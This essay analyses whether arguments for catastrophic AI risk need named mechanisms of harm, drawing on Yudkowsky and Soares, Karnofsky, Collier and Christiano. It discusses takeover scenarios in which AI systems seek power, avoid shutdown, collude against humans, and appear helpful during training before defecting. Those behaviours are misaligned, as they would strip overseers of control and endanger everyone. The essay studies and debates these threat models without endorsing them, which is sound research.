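# Should arguments for AI risk depend on specific physical mechanisms of harm?

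## Where a mechanism of harm enters the argument for AI risk

People who argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk claim that future systems, more capable than today's, could kill or permanently overpower humanity. Some name a mechanism of harm, meaning the physical or technical means by which an AI system would cause the catastrophe, such as a pathogen or a cyberattack. Others don't specify the means. People disagree about whether an argument for AI risk needs to name a mechanism. This matters because an expert can usually object only to a mechanism that somebody has named.

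One person might argue that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, could kill everyone with tiny self-replicating machines. Another might argue only that a superintelligence would win if it came into conflict with humanity. A chemist can dispute whether the self-replicating machines could work, but it is much less clear how a chemist could respond to the second argument.

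Sometimes the same person makes both claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the tiny machines as a usual example in *AGI ruin* (2022). He and Nate Soares later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which likens the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. That comparison does not depend on any particular weapon. But the book also spends three chapters on a detailed story of how an AI takes over, as Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

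The second speaker makes a mechanism-agnostic argument, predicting the outcome of a conflict with advanced AI without specifying how the AI would prevail. Philosophers make such arguments too. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne work from two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. In a footnote, they set aside whether the destruction would come through military weapons, a virus, gradual economic disempowerment or something else. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the reasoning of people who are pessimistic about AI. In one line of reasoning, which 12 speakers used, vastly capable systems have goals that leave no place for humans, which leads to extinction or catastrophic harm, and no step specifies a physical means.

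### The three steps

The usual argument has three steps:

1. Building: developers build very capable AI.
2. Conflict: the AI's aims conflict with humanity's.
3. Success: the AI succeeds against humanity.

Writers divide the argument for AI risk differently, but into similar steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses six premises, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out. The first two concern building the AI, which will be possible and which people will have strong incentives to do. The next two concern conflict. They state that AI with the right aims is much harder to build than AI with the wrong ones, and that some AI with the wrong aims will seek power over humans. The fifth, the success step, is that this power-seeking scales to the full disempowerment of humanity. The sixth is a value judgement that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.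 *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) divides the argument into three parts, the last of which is that badly motivated AI systems could take control of the future, either rapidly or by slowly accumulating power and resources.

The question about mechanisms matters only for the success step. If a physicist proved that tiny self-replicating machines cannot exist, AI companies would have the same reasons to build capable systems, and giving those systems the right aims would be just as hard. Only the estimate of whether a hostile system could win might change.

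People on opposite sides of the debate have examined this step separately. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky defers the question of why AIs might attack and asks only whether they could succeed in killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND who started out sceptical, recounts in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that his team ignored whether AI would try to cause extinction and asked whether it could.

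Definitions can blur the line between the argument's steps, though. Cappelen and colleagues use "extremely powerful" for systems with the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival, which moves part of the success step into their first premise. An expert who expects AI to outthink every human scientist, but doubts that thinking is enough to overpower anyone, would have to say that AI will never be "extremely powerful". Other versions include the success step but keep it very short. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct an argument that ends by going straight from AI's superiority in planning, speed, memory and persuasion to the near-impossibility of regaining control. Any mechanism of harm in that argument would belong between these two claims.

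Human misuse changes the conflict step but not the success step. When a terrorist group directs the AI, the hostile aims are the group's, so the conflict step doesn't require a theory of AI systems' goals. The success step still depends on whether the attack would work.

### What counts as success

"Succeeds against humanity" can mean at least three things, and they call for different means.

Extinction is the hardest outcome for a mechanism to produce. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define it as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens* and stress how widely people are dispersed and how much their dependence on infrastructure varies. According to Vermeer's article, a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A mechanism could therefore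 cause the worst disaster in history without coming close to causing extinction.

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether or not anyone has died. It may not require a weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases where AI systems actively undermine control measures and cases where humans passively cede control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it.

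Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and cannot realistically regain it. People might remain numerous and even prosperous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economic route to this outcome, in which AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop producing resource-intensive goods for people as their share of the money shrinks. This route involves no attack. Economists and political scientists are the experts best placed to object to it, and a chemist's judgment about tiny machines is irrelevant to it.

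These outcomes can also follow one another. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI which had taken control would not need to act quickly and could cause extinction much later. If that is right, the hard part is taking and keeping control, which an objection to some fast way of killing everyone does not address. The reply assumes that humans do not regain control, but definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, while several other definitions require that there be no clear path to regaining control. The definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026)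 takes from this year's International AI Safety Report falls in between, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

Looser terms such as "existential risk" cause more trouble. Swoboda and colleagues propose that it should primarily mean extinction, while Cappelen and colleagues also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AI systems govern and people keep a good deal of personal freedom. "Doom" is even less precise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of about 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and notes that some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or loss of control. Two such estimates may refer to different events, so an objection that should lower one might not affect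 the other.

### Three grades of feasibility objection

A feasibility objection is an expert's argument that a named mechanism is impossible, has no known route, or would take too long, which are three quite different claims.

The strongest objection to a proposed mechanism is that physics forbids it. For example, a phone battery can't give out more energy than went into it. Intelligence can't overcome a physical limit, so if the objection is correct, it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a student.

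A weaker objection is that nobody knows how to make the proposed mechanism work. For example, no known law of physics rules out a pill that fully replaces a night's sleep, but nobody can make one. This kind of objection is about what people know at a given time. Experts in the current state of the field can only partly judge whether a far more capable researcher could find a way.

Some plans involve only familiar steps but would still fail because they would take too long or attract too much notice. An example is digging a swimming pool in a shared garden over a weekend without the neighbours finding out. This kind of objection depends on how many diggers there are and how closely the neighbours watch, so it can become weaker or stronger without any scientific discovery. It can also apply to more than a single design. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review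 of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that living organisms, battles and elections are too complex to predict by thought alone, so even a superintelligence would need slow, error-prone experience of the real world. If so, this is a shared obstacle, meaning one that would block several mechanisms at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares know these objections. The online resources for Chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* list questions that the book addresses, including whether the technology would break the laws of physics and whether a decisive advantage would take a long time to develop.

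People often fail to distinguish between these grades. A contributor to *For FAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compared building molecular nanotechnology to making Lego structures by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded, and added that it was not clear the technology was even possible. That could mean that physics may forbid it, or only that nobody can see how to build it. The first would be a much more serious objection to the mechanism.

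### If, and, or

A conditional probability is the probability that one thing is true given that another is. A traveller's chance of missing a flight might be 2 percent on an ordinary day and 60 percent if the train to the airport breaks down.

The three steps of the argument form a chain of "and" steps, since the catastrophe needs all of them. To find the probability of the whole chain, multiply the probabilities of the steps, each one conditional on the steps before it. With figures invented for the purpose, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that developers build very capable AI, a 50 percent chance that its aims conflict with humanity's if they do, and a 25 percent chance that it succeeds if both of those hold. Then

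$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.1,$$

or 10 percent. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones in just this way. The condition is easy to forget at the success step, where the question is whether a very capable AI with hostile aims would win. Someone who doubts that such an AI will ever exist should lower the first figure and leave the last one alone. Lowering both counts the same doubt twice.

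A list of "or" routes works the other way, because only one has to succeed. Someone locked out of the house might get in through a back window, with a neighbour's spare key, or by calling a locksmith. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of working, all three fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which leaves an 87.5 percent chance of getting in. A stuck window removes only one route. But if it is three in the morning, the neighbour is asleep and the locksmith is closed, so the chances are not independent because the late hour blocks both routes.

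An argument for AI risk can include a named mechanism as a required part of its claim or as one of several possible routes to harm. In the first case, the mechanism can't make the claim more probable: "AI defeats humanity, and does it with tiny machines" is at most as probable as "AI defeats humanity". The contributor to *For FAI* objected to nanotechnology for this reason, calling it a burdensome detail that people add to make the story sound more plausible, even though it makes the story less probable. In the second case, refuting the mechanism rules out only that route. Sienicki and Sienicki write that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk of that pathway, but that a claim about overall risk also has to examine alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities. How far the estimate of overall risk should fall depends partly on routes that nobody has listed.

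### Three views

Much of the dispute over mechanisms is between three views. The first is that a large enough capability advantage determines the outcome, so the argument needs no specific mechanism. This advantage is the margin by which AI systems exceed humans at planning, research, persuasion and other tasks that confer power. The second is that a concrete mechanism illustrates the least a capable AI could do and is not a prediction of what it would do. The third is that anyone who claims AI could cause extinction must describe how, which is the test Vermeer's team set out to apply.

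## The view that a large enough capability advantage settles the outcome

Anyone who could predict every move of a better chess player could play just as well by making those moves. The point goes back to Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who found that he couldn't write about minds much greater than his own. When he tried, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails once such minds exist.

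People who think a large capability advantage settles the outcome accept the point about moves but not Vinge's conclusion. They think a weaker player can often predict who will win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, because it played better than they did, but they knew it would steer towards winning positions. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being more confident of the result it will achieve. On this view, someone who expects a superintelligence to win need not know which weapon it would use, just as someone who bet on Deep Blue did not need to know its moves.

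A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that a person could, in principle, predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. That would take impossibly long, so the limit on prediction applies to what people can foresee with their own judgment in the time they have.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment about a second player, RandomBlue, to address the apparent contradiction in being sure of the result but not of the moves that produce it.

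Suppose an amateur is playing Deep Blue, and before each of the computer's turns she assigns a probability to every legal move. This takes little skill. If she gives each of 20 legal moves 5 percent, she is sure to be well calibrated, meaning that the moves she rates at 5 percent turn up 5 percent of the time. Now suppose she plays RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

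A simplified game, with invented figures, shows how this can happen. Say the game has ten turning points. At each one the computer has three plausible moves, and two of them lose. The amateur can't tell which move is sound, so she gives each a probability of one third. Deep Blue finds the sound move every time. RandomBlue finds it a third of the time, so its chance of getting through all ten turning points is

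$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{59{,}049}.$$

The amateur forecasts individual moves equally well in both games. She knows that Deep Blue will play whichever move is sound, but none of the probabilities she assigns to particular moves reflect this knowledge.

This is why Arbital describes beliefs about consequences as not fully contained in beliefs about actions. They would be for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, who could multiply the conditional probabilities of the moves in every possible game, then add up the probabilities of the games that the computer wins. The answer would have to be the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue. No human can do this calculation, so the amateur has to base her forecast on other evidence, such as Deep Blue's record and the fact that IBM built it to win.

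She should also react differently to a surprising move from each program. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason she missed, and she should expect to do worse than before. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad random draw, so she should expect to win sooner.

People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps even when no intelligence is involved. In the comments on Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), one reader objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path either, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that someone who had the probabilities of every bounce could work out from them that the ball reaches the bottom. In Kasparov's games, the probabilities of every move aren't enough to predict the outcome without also knowing that he is trying to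 win.

### What the forecast depends on

The essay's other example is a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident they will arrive. Yudkowsky says this confidence requires believing that the friend wants to get to the airport, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. If any of these is doubtful, so is the arrival. The third belief depends on the city as well as the friend, since someone who navigates Leeds perfectly may be unable to navigate Lagos.

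An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people can't survey in advance everything it might do. This is more likely in a rich domain, one with too many possibilities and undiscovered facts for anyone to search through. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lack the physics to see why it works. Arbital calls this strong uncontainability, where an agent wins with options that its opponents wouldn't recognise as winning even if they saw them beforehand.

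The argument fails in a simple, closed domain where people already know the best play. No tic-tac-toe player, however intelligent, can do better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Arbital adds that the game has to stay closed, because a machine that could reach the internet might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

The argument that a large enough capability advantage settles the outcome requires a domain in which extra ability keeps improving the chance of winning, as it does in chess. A conflict between AI systems and humanity has far more possibilities than tic-tac-toe, and nobody knows the best play for either side, but that alone doesn't favour the more capable side. A lottery also has millions of possible results, and a genius is no better than anyone else at picking the numbers. Whether the physical world is similar to chess depends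 on how far intelligence can make up for physical limits and slow experiments.

An AI's unpredictability isn't evidence that it is superior to people, either. Arbital notes that an AI can surprise people because it searches possibilities they find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than they are overall. So a long record of AI systems doing strange things doesn't show that they would win a conflict with people.

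### From chess to conquest

Some people doubt that anyone can be better across the board, even at chess. Yudkowsky makes fun of this in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about a small-town player, Mr. Humman, who believes that top players merely have different strengths. He gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master, and a neighbour points out that he would need a rating of about 2330 for that. She is using the Elo system, which rates players on their results. For a player whose rating is higher than the opponent's by $d$ points, the expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

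$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

Under the Elo rating formula, a chess player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 91 percent, and one with an 800-point lead has an expected score of about 99 percent. The formula uses only the difference in ratings, with no information about openings or tactics. It works because if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third too.

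The visiting master in the parable also points out a limit of the comparison, telling Humman that one player can be "just better" at chess because the game's possibilities, though endless, "are not as wide as the Earth".

People who hold this view use historical comparisons to argue about conflicts on the scale of the whole Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an 1825 cavalry regiment with a modern military. The cavalrymen wouldn't have to be stupid to lose, because a technological gap of less than two hundred years is enough. An officer in 1825 who tried to list every way his regiment could lose would have left out guided missiles, so he would have been wrong to feel safer after finding an answer to everything on the list. A chimpanzee's list of the ways humans might threaten chimpanzees would be even less complete.

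Kraus reports the book's reasons for expecting a gap that large, which include an AI's memory, its ability to copy itself within minutes, and its speed. Computer chips switch so much faster than neurons fire that machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, two centuries of thinking would take about ten weeks. But armies needed more than thinking to get from sabres to missiles, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people should think harder about the step from very capable AI to powerful physical technology.

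Some conquests, though, depended on more than the winning side's intelligence or equipment. The Spaniards who took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 fought alongside a far larger number of local allies, and smallpox had swept through the city the year before. The Aztecs could hardly have put smallpox on a list of Spanish weapons, so they were defeated partly by a mechanism they couldn't have named. But the Spaniards hadn't devised it either, so its effect is little evidence of what superior planning achieves. In January 1879, a Zulu army armed mostly with spears destroyed a British force with rifles and artillery at Isandlwana. Britain still won the war that year, which fits the idea that final outcomes are easier to predict than individual battles.

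A bigger problem with the cavalry comparison is that the modern military already has its tanks and missiles, whereas a newly built AI would have to acquire its weapons while humans own the factories.

### The easy call

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares frame the argument as a distinction between easy calls and hard calls. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025), they write that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or what the headlines about AI will be in two years, but they think what would happen to everyone if it arrived soon is an easy call. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the predicted outcome as humans losing control by default, and the book's chapter about the conflict is titled "We'd Lose".

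The book presents its detailed takeover story as one path among many. It says the story could instead have involved thousands of superhuman machines waiting for the right day to strike, and that the different paths "all lead to the same place". Mowshowitz largely agrees. He finds the details hard to predict and the overall direction much easier, but he would put "probably" before "dies" in the title.

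Vingean uncertainty can make someone more confident of a result than of the steps towards it, but it doesn't determine how confident they should be. An amateur playing Deep Blue can be nearly certain of losing because chess has fixed rules, equal starting positions and a long record of games. No comparable record exists of AI systems fighting humanity, which is one reason critics say the argument is untestable.

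### The same argument about aliens

Someone who has just explained why tiny self-replicating machines won't work may be infuriated to hear that the AI would use something else. If "something we haven't thought of" is a good answer, it seems to justify fear of anything. For example, astronomers see no sign of aliens, but one could argue that superintelligent aliens might be hiding, or communicating by unknown methods, and might wipe us out by means nobody has thought of.

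If hostile and vastly more capable aliens arrived, humanity would probably lose, and we can say so without knowing what weapons they would use. But we have no reason to expect such aliens, whereas AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. Appealing to unknown means can therefore support the claim that a very capable opponent would succeed, but not the claim that such an opponent is coming or that it would be hostile.

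Some refutations of specific mechanisms should weaken the argument. If none did, a sceptic could object that no evidence could ever count against it. If someone showed that greater intelligence gave no real edge in hacking, weapons research or biology, that would be evidence that intelligence isn't the decisive advantage the argument's proponents think it is. It should also make them less confident about mechanisms nobody has listed. Showing that one design for a tiny machine is flawed is much weaker evidence, because a more capable designer might find a better one.

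I think this reply succeeds, but it means that people who hold the view can't dismiss every technical objection as a failure of imagination. They have to ask whether each objection concerns a single design or the value of intelligence in general.

### Collier and the defenders' moves

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk magazine, is seriously worried about superintelligence herself, but she objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat the ability to take over the world as something an AI has once it is intelligent enough. "Taking over the world is a two-place function," she wrote in a later comment on LessWrong, meaning that whether an AI can take over depends on both the AI and what it is up against.

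She expects a wide range of ability in which AI systems exceed human experts but can't overthrow humanity alone. The outcome in that range depends on how people respond, with or without the help of other AI systems. She points out that a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world could do so by definition, but this doesn't show that every misaligned superintelligence could.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier also argues that the book's near-certainty depends on a sharp jump from today's systems to overwhelmingly capable ones, and that the book gives little argument for one. If progress is more continuous, people will encounter weaker systems first and can learn from them.

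Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), replies that the argument doesn't need a jump. The AI in the book's story can't improve itself much until well after humans have lost power. Harms agrees that slow progress would help, but doubts that it gives humanity more than one try. He compares the situation to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, which helps, but if the one attempt to deflect the asteroid fails, everyone dies. Similarly, catching a weaker AI in a failed takeover attempt doesn't give anyone experience with an AI that would succeed.

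Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that gradual progress only delays the result. In chess, teams of a human and a computer were once strong, but the human now makes the team worse. Human control over AI systems might become a handicap in the same way.

Collier is right that the outcome depends on both sides, but this doesn't by itself refute the view. The result of a chess game depends on both players, and an amateur still loses to Deep Blue whatever she does. On this view, beyond some level of ability, no response available to the defenders makes much difference. To answer Collier's objection, people who hold the view have to say where that level is and whether the defenders can raise it.

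In chess, a far better player can still lose if it starts with too few pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chess program AlphaZero at about 3500 Elo and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. Without its queen, AlphaZero would drop to roughly 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily, with an expected score of 99.7 percent by the Elo formula. This is an estimate rather than a record of games, and adding up pawns is a crude way to value a queen, especially when the stronger player can set traps.

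Humans start with almost all the resources, including the power stations, laboratories and armies. Kraus suggests ways to keep that advantage, such as tighter security at AI companies and biology labs, and cheap AI monitors that read everything a more capable system writes. But people may give up the advantage themselves by providing AI systems with money, computer access and control of equipment. Collier says the forecast has to take such decisions by the defenders into account.

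The defenders may also have AI systems of their own. Kraus thinks there could be billions of competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and that many of them might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents could collude and leave humans out. Kraus thinks giving AI systems the right aims may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and that it needn't work perfectly to prevent widespread collusion. The disagreement here is about which side most of the AI systems would be on, rather than who would win a fight between AI and humanity.

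A sympathiser replying to Collier concedes that the book doesn't show that extinction is certain, but maintains that superintelligence is extremely dangerous. Collier says she would agree with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of death. That leaves them little to dispute except how high the chance is.

### How large, and how hostile?

The chess argument depends on knowing the opponent's goals. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of Kasparov's games because he knows Kasparov's goals. Yet he and Soares hold that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict, which raises the question of how they can forecast the result without knowing its goals.

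Their answer is that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. Arbital gives the example of people who find a giant alien machine and could recognise that its cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Similarly, someone who doesn't know an AI's final purpose might still expect it to gather resources and avoid shutdown. If so, observers can be surer of an agent's strategies than of its goals.

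The chess argument helps, but it doesn't show that an AI would be hostile. A large capability advantage makes an AI more likely to get what it wants, just as a skilled driver who wants a visitor to catch a flight is more likely to get them there on time. If the AI's aims included people's welfare, the same reasoning would predict a good outcome. The book's case for hostile aims relies on a comparison with natural selection. Kraus doubts that case because evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. The chess argument can't settle this dispute, which belongs to the conflict step.

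That AI would gain a large enough advantage is a separate assumption. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* divides it into the questions of how much more capable than humans AI can become and how easily it could reach that level. Experts disagree about both.

An AI's skill in one field is a poor guide to its advantage in another. The AI in the book's story can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but that ability alone wouldn't show that it could carry out the rest of the story. An AI can be far ahead of people in mathematics and have a much smaller advantage in a conflict over laboratories and power stations.

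The advantage might also come from numbers. Cold Takes contrasts the standard argument about superintelligence with a case in which AI systems have only human-like abilities in research and planning but coordinate with one another against humanity. This version requires less extraordinary AI, but Vingean uncertainty gives it less support, because humans can follow the plans of agents about as capable as themselves and can reasonably ask what those plans would be. If two chess players are equally rated, knowing that both want to win gives a forecast of 50 percent, and a better forecast requires looking at the position on the board.

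## The view that a concrete mechanism serves as a minimum example

When someone asks how an AI would defeat humanity, one can answer by naming a method that would be enough and adding that a more capable agent would use that method or a better one. The method serves as a minimum example rather than a prediction.

Suppose a visitor knows of a bus that goes from the station to the museum in 40 minutes. Her friend, who lives in the city, wants to make the same trip as fast as he can. She may doubt he will take the bus, since he may know a quicker route, but she can be fairly sure he will take 40 minutes or less. Her forecast depends on the bus being real, and it assumes that he can catch it and would skip it only for something at least as fast. If the bus company dropped the route last year, she has no basis for predicting 40 minutes or less, though he might still arrive in 20.

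For a means of winning, $M$, the same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{AI wins}) \ge P(\text{AI could win by using } M),$$

where both probabilities are conditional on a very capable AI with hostile aims. The word "could" answers the complaint, from the *For FAI* discussion, that nanotechnology is a burdensome detail. If there is a 20 percent chance that the AI could win with tiny machines, there is at least a 20 percent chance that it would win, even if it would almost certainly choose another method.

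The inequality assumes that the AI won't pass up a means that works for one that fails. More capable agents presumably blunder less, but they still can. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a computer's threat of mate in one.

### The argument from living cells

The best-known minimum example is nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky uses it to support the claim that a sufficiently capable AI could become overpowering without depending on human infrastructure. He usually picks this example because people have analysed in some detail the least that nanotechnology could achieve, and he thinks even that is enough to support the claim. An AI that needs human factories for its chips and human power stations for its electricity has a reason to keep people around, but it might lose that reason if its machines could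 copy themselves from common materials.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that microscopic factories which copy themselves using sunlight already exist, though they grant that the idea sounds fantastical. Algae are about a micron wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes assemble proteins from genetic instructions, and essentially the same ribosomes build porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria. The existence of algae therefore shows that physics allows self-replicating machines.

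The example of algae is not enough to support the argument, because algae have existed for over a billion years and have not overpowered humans. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that biology sets only a lower limit on what is possible, and that a good designer could go far beyond it because natural selection is a poor designer.

For one thing, natural selection is slow. In a population of $N$ organisms, a new mutation that improves reproduction by a fraction $s$ takes roughly $2\ln N / s$ generations to spread to all of them, if it spreads at all. For a population of 100,000 and a 3 percent advantage, which is large for a mutation, that comes to

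$$\frac{2 \ln 100{,}000}{0.03} \approx 768 \text{ generations},$$

or something like 19,000 years for humans. The mutation also has a 94 percent chance of dying out by luck before then.

Selection is also bad at making several changes at once when none of them helps alone. If a useful mechanism needs five genes, and each occurs independently in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five. As a result, the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its voice box runs down the whole neck, loops around the main artery near the heart and comes back up, a path of about fifteen feet. The equivalent nerve took a direct path in fish, and no series of small, useful changes has rerouted it since.

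Engineers have already outperformed biology in many ways. Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, and transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a 1998 design by Robert Freitas for an artificial red blood cell, a microscopic pressure vessel that by his calculations would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Nobody has built one. They concede that this exact design might well fail, but an engineer needs only one design that works, and they think this one shows how much room there is to improve on biology.

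### From "possible" to "soon"

Cells prove that some self-replicating machines are possible. The minimum example needs much better machines, which an AI could design and build soon enough to matter in a conflict.

The comparison with aircraft shows why "much better" is a big step. An aircraft carries more than a bird, but it can't find its own fuel or reproduce, and it depends on refineries, runways and factories. Transistors also require some of the most elaborate factories ever built. In both cases engineers surpassed biology on one measure by giving up self-sufficiency, which the nanotechnology example needs. A machine as tough as diamond that also copied itself from sunlight and air would combine advantages that no organism or human machine has combined. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that trees already make wood largely out of air, and that cells use proteins to lay down bone. That weakens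 the objection, but wood and bone are very different from diamond, and experts dispute whether such diamond-like machines could work.

Even if they could, cells are little evidence of how long it would take to build them. People have always watched birds fly, but the first powered aeroplane didn't fly until 1903.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that physical possibility doesn't mean early smarter-than-human AIs could build such technology. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because they see the design work as mostly a matter of thinking and don't expect testing to take long. The LessWrong post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues instead that even if such machines are possible, making them would take focused physical research, which today would have to involve top human-run laboratories. People might then notice the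 project or refuse to take part.

Some invented figures show how these doubts add up. Say there is an 80 percent chance that much better machines are possible, a 50 percent chance that a superintelligence could design them if so, and a 40 percent chance that it could then build them quickly enough to win. The minimum example puts the AI's chance of winning at no less than

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.16,$$

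or 16 percent. If a chemist's objection cuts the first figure to 10 percent, the minimum drops to 2 percent. The AI's real chance of winning might still be far higher, but nanotechnology would no longer be a reason to think so.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology. They think a superintelligence might find something faster, and they expect whatever it did to be "at least that decisive". They also think humanity would lose even if no such technology were possible, and they deliberately left nanotechnology out of the takeover story in their book.

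If the example failed, proponents of this view would lose their main illustration of how an AI could win suddenly and soon do without human industry. Their general argument about capability advantages could survive, but without support from the example. If that failure wouldn't change their confidence, the example was only an illustration, and readers shouldn't count it as evidence that an AI would win.

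### Examples that use existing means

Karnofsky's case, in which human-level AI systems work together against humanity, relies on much more ordinary abilities. In his 2022 article on Cold Takes, he assumes each system can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and he estimates how many systems there might be.

Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one can use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes $10^{30}$ operations for training and $10^{14}$ operations per second for each copy. The training computation would then be enough for

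$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

of work, or 300 million copies working for a year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research to make themselves cheaper to run. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

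These figures were rough and based on such a system arriving around 2036. But the argument can hold even if they are far off. If each copy took a hundred times as much computing power to run, there would still be 3 million copies at first, more than ten times Google's staff.

Karnofsky's assumption that the AI systems coordinate is more fragile. If a large share of them sided with humans, his argument from their numbers would be much weaker. He is also much more specific about the start of the conflict than the end. He writes that a large enough population of AI systems could develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilization, so his final step also relies on things that don't exist yet. This is less speculative than molecular machines, since people develop new weapons all the time, but they use factories and supply chains, which the AI systems would have to acquire.

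If Karnofsky's example failed, he would have to give up the claim that human-level AI is enough. He could still use the standard argument about superintelligence, which he expects has already convinced many readers.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two routes to disaster in *What failure looks like* (2019) that don't require a new weapon. One arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. A police force can cut reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging reports. Machine learning is good at finding whatever improves a measurable result, so as people hand over more decisions to it, the measurements could keep improving while the things people care about get worse. Investors might grow richer on paper while losing real influence. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

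The other route begins with training, where developers keep the AI systems that perform well. A system that wants more influence therefore has a good reason to perform well, and to seem helpful if that is what developers test. Such systems might cooperate until a war or natural disaster left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automated systems, and then stop. There might also be no visible disaster, and military leaders could give an order and find that it isn't carried out.

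Christiano writes that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", but he offers these stories as a realistic picture of failure, which is more than a minimum example requires. If a critic showed that AI systems would probably take some other route, that would weaken Christiano's forecast, but a minimum example would still hold as long as the systems could take this one.

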